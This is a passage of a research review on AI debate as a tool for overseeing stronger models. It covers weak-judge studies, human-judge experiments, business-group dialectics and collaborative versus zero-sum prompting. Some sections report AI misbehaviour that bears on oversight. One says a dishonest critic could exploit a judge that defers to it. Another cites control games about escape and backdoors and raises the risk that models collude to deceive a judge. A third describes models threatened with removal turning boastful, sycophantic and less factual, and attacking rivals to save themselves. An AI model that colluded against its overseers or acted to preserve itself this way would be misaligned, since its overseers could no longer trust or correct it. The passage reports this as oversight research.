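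The later paper *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) casts some doubt on the second condition. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (the share of cases it labelled correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right but 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Part of this gap arises because critics make more mistakes on hard problems, which are also hard for the judge. But the researchers conclude that much of the benefit probably comes from the critic's better judgement, which the judge often just approves.

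This would mean that a judge can work through a problem in writing and still follow the critic. That does little harm when the critic is trying to be right, as it was in these experiments, but a critic trying to get a wrong solution accepted could probably exploit this tendency.

### One critique is nearly enough

Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Removing the later speeches made no significant difference in the pairs that benefited, and the judge gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. Extra computation doesn't seem to explain the gain, since adding a second consultant raised macro-F1 by a statistically insignificant 2.1 points for the larger Qwen pair on code.

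In June, Elasky and colleagues added three pairs that worked on mathematics and reported that debate beat consultancy in five of the eight pairs overall. Their full results, as macro-F1 multiplied by 100, also show how the judge did when it saw only the solution:

| Task | Debater / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
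| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

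The maths results favour debate less than the count of five out of eight suggests. With gpt-oss, debate beat consultancy by 6.4 points, but the judge did just as well when it saw only the solution. The gap arose because consultancy persuaded the judge to accept wrong solutions. With the larger Qwen pair, debate beat consultancy by 15.5 points on maths, but beat showing the judge only the solution by just 4.9. The three gains on logic and code remain large against that same baseline, at 15 to 19 points.

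A commenter on the June article also objected to the use of macro-F1. Consultancy makes judges accept more solutions, and macro-F1 can favour a judge whose verdicts are more evenly split, even if both judges are guessing. The researchers replied that on code, guessing at the larger Qwen judge's acceptance rates would score 49.8 in debate and 48.7 in consultancy. That difference explains only about one point of debate's 14-point lead. Plain accuracy also rose by 7.6 to 10.9 points for the three original pairs.

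The same commenter thought the procedure sounded more like a grader with some extra help than like adversarial debate, and the researchers agreed that it is not adversarial. The critic may side with the proposer, so the gains do not come from forcing it to object. The procedure therefore differs from both zero-sum debate and an antithesis that has to attack every thesis. The judge benefited from the independent opinion of a model that was better at spotting mistakes and was free to report that it had found none.

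Every judge in these experiments came from the same model family as its critic. Models from one family may understand each other's arguments unusually well, but they may also overlook the same errors, so the results could differ if the judge and critic came from different families.

### Larger gaps in ability

Debate can help people supervise models far more capable than themselves only if it keeps working as the gap in capability widens. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) estimates how quickly it stops working. The paper treats oversight as a game between an overseer and a model trying to defeat it, and rates the players on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points above another should win about ten games in eleven.

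Engels and colleagues took a rating of each model's general ability from a public leaderboard and separately rated how well it played judge and debater. In debates about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but no better at winning as debaters. Engels and colleagues find this promising because it suggests that a capable judge could withstand very persuasive debaters. On another set of questions, however, the judges' ratings also hardly rose with general ability.

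The researchers then used these ratings to estimate the chance of successful oversight when the strongest model is 400 points above the first trusted overseer. They allowed for a chain of overseers, where each model that passes helps to supervise a slightly stronger one, and used the number of steps that gives the highest chance of success.

| Game | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
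| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, where players look for a hidden opponent | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor in code | 10.0% |
| Stopping a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate's higher success rate than the other games is misleading because a judge who picks a side at random is right 50% of the time, while random play almost never wins the other games. At a 400-point gap, debate is only 1.7 percentage points better than chance, and the estimates fall further as the gap grows.

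These estimates are extrapolated from fitted lines, and come from debates in which the debaters had to defend assigned answers, so they may not apply to the proposer and critic in Elasky's experiments. The estimates could also be too optimistic, because they assume that the debaters really oppose each other. Engels and colleagues note that advanced models might instead cooperate to deceive the judge.

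### Questions without an answer key

A program could check the answers in the code and logic experiments. Elasky and colleagues ultimately hope to use debate to judge things like research ideas and experimental designs, but they have not tested it on these, where it is difficult even to find out whether a judge is right.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, then revised their scores after discussing them with a partner. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals where one researcher felt strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. A model has to pick the proposal that the researcher preferred.

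The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researcher 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other experienced researchers. Most other models scored close to 50%, the score expected from guessing. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the ranking of the models means little.

Some of the errors had little to do with the quality of the research. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs where the two proposals answered different questions.

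These models judged without debate, so *TASTE* does not show whether a critic would help them. But the results suggest that Elasky's first condition would be hard to meet. A critic that can barely tell a good proposal from a bad one can give the judge little help, and a research proposal rarely contains a claim as easy to test as a program's output.

The human labels are uncertain too. Researchers agreed with colleagues outside their pair on proposals that answered the same question 53% of the time before the discussions and 49% after. Agreement reached 68% only among judgements in which the researcher was strongly confident, the kind Baig and colleagues used to build the benchmark. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and argued that neither they nor the models had enough time or resources to form a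 considered opinion.

*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) compared the choices of eight models with the directions that researchers had proposed for future work in their papers. The models agreed with the researchers 45.0% to 67.5% of the time. The study does not treat the researchers' choices as correct, so a disagreement is not necessarily a mistake. But different models seemed to share some of the preferences that set them apart from the researchers, so a panel of models could share a bias, as a jury can.

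## Experiments with human judges and human groups

People may respond to a debate differently from the models used as judges in their place. Experiments with human judges are much smaller than those with model judges because a person takes several minutes to reach each verdict. In older research, groups of people argued both sides of a decision and then settled on an answer, which is close to what a model does in thesis-antithesis prompting.

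### The first debates with human judges

The earliest experiments found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish and colleagues (2022) had people who knew a long story write one argument for the right answer to a question and one for a wrong answer. Judges, who had a short time to skim the story, were no more accurate with the arguments than without them. Passages that people had selected from the story did help. A second experiment that year added a round of counterarguments, which also made no difference.

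In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues (2023) then hid the story from the judges completely and allowed longer debates. The debaters were also people. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Two of the researchers judged 36 of the debates and got all of them right. One of these researchers concluded that more careful judges could have avoided many of the errors in debates, but not those in consultancies.

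*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* then replaced the human debaters with models. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. As in the work by Michael and colleagues, the judges did not have the text that the debaters could quote. People who supervise an AI system will often have no text for debaters to quote, and they may already have an opinion about the answer.

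### Judges who already have an opinion

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Each participant judged several factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. They gave a first verdict, questioned either two copies of GPT-4o arguing opposite sides or a single consultant over three rounds, and gave a final verdict. The models could cite reference sources. The consultant argued for the right answer about half the time.

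Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies. The ten-point difference in final accuracy is statistically significant, although all the verdicts came from only 68 people.

Debate raised accuracy by about seven percentage points both among people with mainstream beliefs and among sceptics. Consultancy lowered the mainstream group's accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9% but raised the sceptics' from 59.3% to 64.3%. Debate therefore beat consultancy by 15.2 points in the mainstream group and by 4.7 among sceptics, which is why the paper describes the improvement as largest for people with mainstream beliefs. The 4.7-point lead was not significant (p = 0.2), although a figure caption in the same paper gives p < 0.01.

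The version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* from the machine learning conference NeurIPS adds claims about climate change. Across the two topics, debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 percentage points.

In October 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reported a larger study by Maria Victoria Carro and colleagues, with 507 participants. The researchers chose topics that most people know little about, such as exascale computers and mirror-image molecules, so that participants would have weaker opinions than people have about COVID-19.

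Participants first said which of two general statements they believed, for example that someone had built aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound or that no one had. The researchers wanted about half of each group to start with the wrong belief, so where one belief was too common, they randomly removed some participants who held it. The debate group ended up with 47 people who held the right general belief and 45 who held the wrong one, and the consultancy group with 48 and 32.

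Each participant then chose between two more specific statements that followed from the general ones. In the aircraft example, one statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market. The other was that it funded exploratory research and then decided such flights were not viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated the question for three rounds, each writing at most 100 words per round, and the participant chose again.

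Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who read a debate (p = 0.028). It fell from 51.25% to 48.75% among the 80 who questioned a consultant, a change of two people. The consultancy group's average confidence nevertheless rose more, from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, compared with 58 to 68 in the debate group.

The debate group's starting accuracy was unusually low, so some of its improvement could be a return to a more typical score. The two groups' final scores are also only about nine points apart, with a margin of error of about 15. The evidence looks stronger when the people who started out right are separated from those who started out wrong. The numbers that the two studies report imply the following rates:

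| Study and procedure | Wrong answers that people corrected | Right answers that people gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Carro, debate | 35% | 11% |
| Carro, consultancy | 41% | 44% |
| Rahman, debate | 45% | 15% |
| Rahman, consultancy | 46% | 31% |

After reading a debate, people gave up wrong answers more often than right ones. Random changes would have affected both equally often, so a low starting score cannot explain the whole gain. The table also shows that having an opponent helped people keep their right answers. A lone consultant led people to correct at least as many of their mistakes as a debate did, but it also talked many more of them out of right answers.

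In experiments by Rahman and colleagues, a consultant arguing without an opponent persuaded people of true answers more often than false ones. When it argued against a participant's first answer, 75% of those who had been wrong switched to the right answer, while 51% of those who had been right switched to the wrong one.

The cheap-talk model predicts no gain from debate if judges can check nothing. Carro and colleagues did not let participants look anything up, but participants could still compare the arguments with what they remembered. In the aircraft debate, the debater defending the true statement pointed out that Concorde, the supersonic passenger jet, began commercial service in 1976. The other debater replied that a government cannot ban something that does not functionally exist, an argument that anyone who remembers Concorde can reject.

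Other explanations are possible. As in the earlier experiments with assigned positions, honesty training may have weakened the false side, and the debaters could not choose which false claims to defend. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts in each subject check them.

### Whether a correction spreads

If a debate teaches a judge something about a subject, the judge should also do better on related questions. Carro and colleagues tested this with another 89 people, who read a debate on one question and then answered a different one on the same subject, such as whether a supersonic aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight.

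These participants were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the earlier question before the debate. The paper concludes that the benefit seems to transfer, because people who answered the question that the models had debated were right almost as often, at 57.6%.

That conclusion is too strong. The p-value for the 58.4% is 1.0 after a correction for the number of tests, which raises p-values but caps them at 1. Even without the correction, 52 right answers out of 89 would give a p-value of about 0.14 against guessing. The similarity to the other group is also weak evidence, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −15 to +13 percentage points, so the benefit may transfer fully or not at all.

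### The same debates before model judges

Language models judged the same debates with mixed results:

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after it | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.30% | 57.61% | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | 0.068 |
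| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < 0.01 |

The "weaker AI models" in the paper's title are weaker than the debater, not weaker than people. Claude Sonnet 4 was still right far more often after its accuracy fell than people were after theirs rose. The models had probably learned many of the relevant facts in training, so a debate could add little. In the experiments with a hidden story, by contrast, no judge could know the answer in advance. The results may also have depended on whether the debater was better than the judge at recognising the right answer, as Elasky's first condition requires.

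To create model judges with mistaken beliefs, Carro and colleagues prompted each model to hold either the true or the false general belief. Debate then raised the overall accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1% and of GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%. Claude Sonnet 4 moved slightly further towards whichever belief it was given. Its accuracy went from 91.4% to 93.4% with the true belief and from 13.1% to 8.1% with the false one, but neither change was significant.

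These numbers are hard to interpret because the prompt told the judge both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise its view if the debate gave good enough reasons. A model that kept its false belief might have been unpersuaded, or it might have been following the first instruction. Human participants who hold a false belief are not playing an assigned role.

The two studies also had different results with personas. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o judges the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants. After a debate, these judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 69.8% for judges without personas and 70.1% for people. In the later study, the accuracy of models with assigned beliefs was mostly close to that of people.

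### Voting and discussion among judges

Researchers have suggested using juries to protect against a single judge's errors. Carro and colleagues tested voting by putting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. They formed the groups after the experiment, using verdicts they had already collected, so the members never met.

With a simple majority vote, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the person's stated confidence raised the figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. If two people with a confidence of 40 chose one statement and a third with a confidence of 90 chose the other, the third person's choice would win the weighted vote.

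These gains of 19 points look larger than those from a single judge partly because majority voting moves accuracy further from 50% in either direction. If three independent judges are each right with probability *p*, their majority is right with probability *p*²(3 − 2*p*), so a rise in individual accuracy from 45% to 60% raises the majority's accuracy from about 43% to 65%. The people in the 72 groups individually improved by about 13 points.

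The study gives little evidence that weighting votes by confidence matters. The weighted vote got only two more groups right than the simple majority, both before and after the debate. Weighting is still a reasonable idea, since people who were more confident after a debate were more often right. Human verdicts were right 61% of the time overall, and 74% of the time when given with a confidence of at least 75.

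Discussion did not significantly improve accuracy. After reading a debate and giving a verdict, 127 people joined a chat room with other participants for three to ten minutes, where a coordinator encouraged everybody to contribute. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after the debate, though not significantly, and was 62.2% after the discussion. Their average confidence rose from 66 to 71 during the discussion. Another 105 people discussed the question with two language models that argued for opposite statements. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference that could also be due to chance.

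The study's panels of model judges give a more detailed picture of discussion, but all of their members had assigned beliefs. Some panels consisted of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Others mixed five models and gave each judge a different persona. The table shows how often a judge who was in the minority after the debate changed its answer during the discussion:

| Panel | Minority judge was right | Minority judge was wrong |
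|---|---|---|
| 3 copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| 7 copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| 3 mixed judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| 7 mixed judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

Judges in a correct minority gave in to the majority more often than judges in a mistaken minority in the uniform panels, but less often in the mixed panels. The reversal was statistically significant only for panels of seven (p < 0.001, compared with p = 0.21 for panels of three). Discussion raised the accuracy of the mixed seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, while that of the uniform seven-judge panels fell from 50.9% to 48.1%.

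Wrong answers may have been more persuasive among copies of the same model. The paper acknowledges another possible explanation, that Claude Sonnet 4 was less likely to give up the false beliefs than the true ones. The mixed panels differed in both models and personas, so it is also unclear which kind of variety helped. The human data do not show the same pattern.

Requiring the uniform panels, each made up of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% (p = 0.022). Most of the loss came from panels where the majority had started with the true belief, whose accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. The human discussion groups didn't have to reach a consensus, so these experiments don't show whether the requirement would lower people's accuracy too.

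### Dialectical inquiry in business groups

Management researchers had been studying groups that do have to agree since long before language models. In 1969 Richard Mason proposed dialectical inquiry as a way for companies to test their strategic plans, drawing on Hegel. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986), in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making*, compared three ways for a group to decide on a business case:

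- **Dialectical inquiry:** Half the group proposes a plan and lists its assumptions. The other half develops opposite assumptions and a counterplan. They debate until they agree on a set of assumptions, and then write a plan based on it.
- **Devil's advocacy:** Half the group proposes a plan, and the other half criticises it without offering another. The first half revises the plan until both halves accept it.
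- **Consensus:** The whole group discusses the case freely until everybody accepts a plan.

Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy, which both required opposition, produced better recommendations and better assumptions than free discussion. Dialectical inquiry also produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy. Members of the consensus groups made worse decisions but were more satisfied, more willing to work together again and more accepting of the decision, so a group's satisfaction with its answer is poor evidence that the answer is good.

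This experiment is the closest human evidence for a synthesis step, because the groups that used dialectical inquiry had to merge their opposed positions. It suggests that agreement does less harm when the group has first set out a serious alternative. But all three methods ended in agreement, so the experiment did not test whether a synthesis is better than giving both plans to an independent judge. A business case also has no answer key, so "quality" here means the raters' opinion of the plans.

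In *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989), groups that used either form of opposition made better recommendations than their average member, whereas consensus groups did not. Beating the average member is a fairly low bar. If three members' plans would have scored 50, 60 and 80, a group plan that scored 70 would beat their average of 63 but be worse than the best member's plan.

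Later experiments gave conflicting results about which form of opposition is better. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared 25 groups with a complex planning task. Groups using devil's advocacy produced better assumptions than those using dialectical inquiry, the reverse of the 1986 result, but took longer to produce a plan. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) reports two experiments in which business students and experienced managers ran simulated companies. Dialectical inquiry left their companies in the best long-term position, and participants liked it more than either of the other methods, again contrary to the earlier finding.

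Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis, which pooled the results of earlier experiments, compared devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry with advice from an expert whom nobody challenges. Devil's advocacy did better than the unchallenged expert, while the results for dialectical inquiry were less clear. Valacich and Schwenk, who studied groups that met in person or by computer, later summarised past research more favourably, saying that both methods improve on expert advice. The unchallenged expert closely resembles the consultant in AI experiments, so in both this literature and the debate studies, criticism usually improves on a single adviser.

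Cosier points out that the main difference between the methods is that dialectical inquiry requires a specific alternative plan, and suggests that a group might get the same benefits from criticism alone. Prompts for language models differ in the same way. Abbasloo's antithesis has to suggest another answer, as in dialectical inquiry, while Candussio's does not. The human experiments give no firm reason to prefer either kind of prompt.

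The members of a business group also bring different knowledge and experience, so opposition may help partly by getting them to share it. A single model that writes both sides would not get this benefit.

### Sincere and assigned dissent

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist who studies dissent, has questioned whether assigned opposition works as well as sincere opposition. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which each participant discussed a compensation case with what appeared to be other people, but the researchers had written all of their arguments in advance. Two of them agreed with the participant that the compensation should be low. In some conditions, a third argued for a high sum, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate, with identical arguments in both cases.

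Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. After hearing the devil's advocate, they mostly thought of further support for the view they already held. Sincere dissent prompted them to think about the case more widely.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared a sincere dissenter with three devil's advocates by measuring the number and quality of the solutions that people came up with. One advocate was known to agree with the assigned argument, another was known to disagree with it, and the third's opinion was unknown. The sincere dissenter led to better results than any of them, including the advocate who was known to believe the argument.

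In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth's explanation is that nobody can really argue with a person who is pretending. A sincere opponent answers back and may be persuaded, but someone playing a part has no view to change. Nemeth also says that a single challenge to a unanimous majority frees others to think for themselves, even if the challenger is wrong.

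This seems to conflict with the debate experiments, where human judges benefited even though the debaters defended assigned positions, but the tasks were different. Nemeth's participants had to think of new ideas, whereas the judges only had to choose between two given answers. A judge can use the fact about Concorde even if the debater that presented it was assigned its position. Assigned opposition may be good enough for choosing between answers but less useful for finding an answer that neither side has proposed, which is the purpose of a synthesis.

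Nemeth's finding is about how people react when they know somebody is playing a part, and a model reading its own antithesis may not react the same way. Nikeghbal and colleagues found that labels do affect models, which gave up right answers more often when told they had written the opposing argument themselves. But their test measured how often models changed their answers, while Nemeth measured the quality and variety of people's thoughts. A closer comparison would give models identical objections, some labelled sincere and others assigned, and score the new solutions they produced.

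### Averaging two estimates from one mind

Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, tested a form of thesis and antithesis that needs only one person. Participants estimated the dates of historical events. They then assumed their first estimate was wrong, thought of reasons why, considered whether it was too early or too late, and made a second estimate. The researchers averaged the two estimates, a method they call dialectical bootstrapping.

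Averaging works best when the two errors point in opposite directions. Suppose an event happened in 1800. Estimates of 1760 and 1820 are wrong by 40 and 20 years, but their average, 1790, is wrong by only 10. The error of an average is never larger than the average of the two errors, but it can be larger than the error of the first estimate. Somebody who first said 1790 and then 1750 would get an average of 1770, which is wrong by 30 years instead of 10.

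In the experiment, when people considered why their first estimate might be wrong and then made a second, averaging the two reduced the error of the first by about 4%. The reduction was close to zero for people who made a second estimate without this step. Averaging with another person's estimate reduced the error by about 7%, so arguing with oneself gave somewhat more than half the benefit of a second person. In 2013 Chris White and John Antonakis disputed how Herzog and Hertwig had measured these gains, and Herzog and Hertwig published a defence of the method.

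The same arithmetic applies to models. Averaging a model's two estimates will help if the second tends to miss on the other side of the truth, but it will help much less if both come from the same mistaken belief. The human result does not show how often a model prompted for an antithesis would err in the opposite direction.

Herzog and Hertwig averaged each participant's two estimates, so participants never had to decide which was better. A model writing a synthesis usually has to judge between the two sides, and it may favour the wrong one, as GPT-5 did in the physics example.

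Averaging is also the wrong rule when one side has proof. If a model gives a 90% probability that 1,001 is prime, and then 10% after finding that 7 × 143 = 1,001, the average is 50%. But the factorization proves that 1,001 is not prime, so the second estimate should have been zero and should have replaced the first.

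## Direct comparisons of competitive and cooperative prompts

In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Yongqiang Chen and colleagues gave the same models the same questions under the rules of zero-sum debate, consensus-seeking discussion and collaborative debate. The paper's proofs favour collaborative debate partly because of which equilibria they compare, so its experiments are the better evidence.

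The models had to decide whether a response written by GPT-4 contained an error. The benchmark, RealMistake, has 140 responses for each of three tasks: writing a maths problem that meets a list of requirements, checking claims against supplied evidence, and deciding whether a question is answerable. About 62% of the responses contain an error.

### The collaborative prompt

Two models first answer separately. If they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, each defends its answer over several rounds, and a judge reads the exchange and decides. The prompt tells each debater to:

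- quote the task's requirements exactly, for a program to verify
- name two to four checks that would settle the question, and apply them to both answers
- supply what the other debater missed, and accept or limit its strongest correct point
- state one plausible weakness in its own argument
- end with an answer, which may differ from the one it was defending, and a confidence between 0 and 1.

The zero-sum version assigns the debaters opposite answers, as in the 2024 experiments by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues. The consensus-seeking version has them revise their answers towards agreement.

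### Results over ten runs

Chen and colleagues mainly report F2, a score that combines precision and recall but gives recall more weight. Precision (P) is the share of flagged responses that contain an error, and recall (R) is the share of faulty responses that get flagged. The formula is F2 = 5PR / (4P + R). A precision of 90% with a recall of 50% gives 0.55, and swapping the two values gives 0.78.

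The table shows average F2, multiplied by 100, over ten runs. The first model in each pair was also the judge.

| Debaters | Collaborative | Consensus | Zero-sum | Better model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 | 83.5 | 82.1 | 62.1 | 81.0 |
| Llama 3.1, GPT-4o-mini | 83.1 | 82.4 | 71.0 | 81.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Small | 79.4 | 76.9 | 42.9 | 81.0 |
| Llama 3.1, Mistral Small | 79.8 | 77.2 | 60.8 | 77.3 |

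Collaborative debate scored 12 to 37 points higher than zero-sum debate, but only about 1 to 3 points higher than consensus-seeking discussion. It also beat the better model alone in three of the four rows. In the fourth, GPT-4o-mini was paired with Mistral Small, a much weaker model that scored 62.4 alone, and the pair scored 1.5 points lower than GPT-4o-mini alone.

Removing the quotation check, the confidence statement and the self-criticism from the prompt made little difference. In a single run with Llama 3.1 as judge and GPT-4o-mini as its partner, F2 fell from 86.2 to 85.6. Consensus-seeking discussion scored 85.5 with the same pair.

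### A judge that flags everything

A judge that called every response faulty would have 100% recall and about 62% precision, giving an F2 of about 89, which is higher than any score in the table. F2 suits a user who minds missed errors much more than false alarms, but on this benchmark a judge can get a high F2 while hardly distinguishing faulty responses from correct ones.

For single runs, the paper also reports F1, which weights precision and recall equally. Together, the two scores show how many responses each judge flagged. On the maths task, collaborative debate between GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 flagged 135 of the 140 responses: all 87 faulty ones and 48 of the 53 sound ones. Across all three tasks, it flagged 383 responses, compared with 204 for zero-sum debate.

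The next table gives approximate accuracy, calculated from the same scores. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty responses flagged and the share of sound responses passed, so a judge that flags everything scores 50%. Each cell gives collaborative debate first and zero-sum debate second.

| Debaters | F2 | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 | 86 / 56 | 64% / 57% | 54% / 58% |
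| Llama 3.1, GPT-4o-mini | 86 / 80 | 64% / 62% | 54% / 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Small | 79 / 34 | 65% / 49% | 59% / 55% |
| Llama 3.1, Mistral Small | 82 / 64 | 65% / 58% | 57% / 56% |
| GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1 | 82 / 25 | 68% / 46% | 63% / 53% |
| Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 | 85 / 57 | 69% / 55% | 63% / 55% |

Collaborative debate was more accurate for every pair of models, but the gap was 1 to 23 points, compared with 6 to 57 points for F2 scores. Its balanced accuracy was lower for the two pairs made up of GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1, and clearly higher only for pairs that included DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model.

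Collaboration's advantage over single models looks even weaker. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 were each right about 64% of the time alone, the same as when they debated collaboratively. DeepSeek-R1 alone was right about 71% of the time, more often than any debate in the table, but its F2 was 74, below GPT-4o-mini's 82. The higher F2 when GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 collaborated therefore came from flagging more responses, not from telling good ones from bad ones more reliably.

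The harm from zero-sum debate does not depend entirely on the choice of score. Chen and colleagues also tested two smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, on the school-level maths problems in GSM8K. When allowed eight model calls per question, zero-sum debate was right 47.4% of the time, compared with 90.2% for collaborative debate and 91.4% for Qwen alone. More debate made zero-sum debate much less accurate, as it was right 88.4% of the time when allowed four calls.

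### What the debaters wrote

The transcripts suggest why the judges did badly after zero-sum debates. Debaters misrepresented the task's requirements and made claims more confidently than the evidence allowed. In one example, a debater misled the judge by calling a response "fundamentally flawed". In consensus-seeking discussions, the more common problem was that debaters copied each other's arguments almost word for word instead of checking them.

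An independent rater also assessed claims from cases where the two models initially disagreed. Collaborative debates had the largest share of supported claims, and zero-sum debates had the largest share of contradicted ones. Consensus-seeking discussions settled these disagreements mostly regardless of which model was right. These results are better evidence for cooperation than the F2 scores, because flagging more responses would not by itself make the debaters' claims more accurate.

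### Was the comparison fair?

The zero-sum debaters were at a disadvantage because they argued over every response, even when both models had initially agreed, so one of them had to attack an answer they shared. The collaborative procedure skipped the debate in these cases. The models disagreed on only about 25% to 40% of responses, so this difference affected most of the benchmark.

Chen and colleagues therefore ran zero-sum debate with the same shortcut. Its scores rose but stayed below those of collaborative debate for every pair. They also stayed below the scores of collaborative debate without the shortcut, so zero-sum debate's initial lack of the shortcut explains only part of the gap.

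Continuing to argue after both sides agree can do harm even when nobody has to defend a false answer. Elasky and colleagues examined a sample of code debates in which both debaters called a solution correct and the judge accepted it at first, but rejected it after further speeches. The judge had often made up its own counterexample, sometimes with arithmetic mistakes, and trusted it over both debaters.

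The main experiments also did not test a weak judge, because the judge was the same model as one of the debaters and could see the whole task. In the closest test of a weak judge, two copies of GPT-4o-mini debated before Mistral-7B, a weaker model. Collaborative debate scored an average F2 of 74.4 and zero-sum debate 53.2, both below the 82.2 that GPT-4o-mini scored alone. When GPT-4o-mini was also the judge, the scores were 80.9 and 61.2, so neither kind of debate improved on a single copy's answers.

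### Raising the stakes

*The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma et al., 2025) tested the effect of making losing sound much worse. Four leading models of the time (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4) proposed answers over several rounds, reading one another's proposals as they went. The competitive prompt called the discussion a zero-sum game with one winner and said the loser would be removed from the platform. It also told the models that completing the task came first.

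The researchers measured accuracy on difficult search questions as the share of responses that contained the right answer. For research proposals and persuasive essays, which have no single right answer, they measured factuality. They extracted the claims in each text, searched the web for evidence, and had a model rate each claim as 1 (true), 0.5 (partly true) or 0 (false).

| Task and measure | Ordinary debate | Threat of removal | Threat and neutral commentator |
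|---|---|---|---|
| Search questions, accuracy | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Research proposals, factuality | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Persuasive essays, factuality | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |

The threat lowered search accuracy only slightly but roughly halved the factuality of the essays. It also made the models boast more and use more inflammatory language. Some of the loss in factuality may have come from the models arguing about each other instead of the subject. In the essay task, answers drifted off topic in 80.7% of cases, up from 14.7%. But drift cannot be the whole explanation, because factuality also dropped in the research task, where drift fell from 25.4% to 17.5%.

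The neutral commentator scored each proposal after every round and advised the models on how to improve it. This reduced the boasting and hostility, and factuality partly recovered. However, search accuracy fell to half of what it had been under the threat alone, so better behaviour in a discussion does not reliably indicate better answers. Ma and colleagues suggest that the comments made the models converge and discouraged the speculative guesses that a difficult search requires.

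When the commentator instead favoured particular models regardless of what they wrote, the models became more sycophantic. Having the models vote for the worst proposal reduced the hostility, but they increasingly criticised rivals to save themselves as the rounds went on.

The experiment shows that a threatening prompt can make models argue badly. It is weaker evidence about zero-sum debate before a judge, because four models competed instead of two, and the scores were for the models' own proposals, not for the verdict of a judge who had read both sides.

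### Other head-to-head tests

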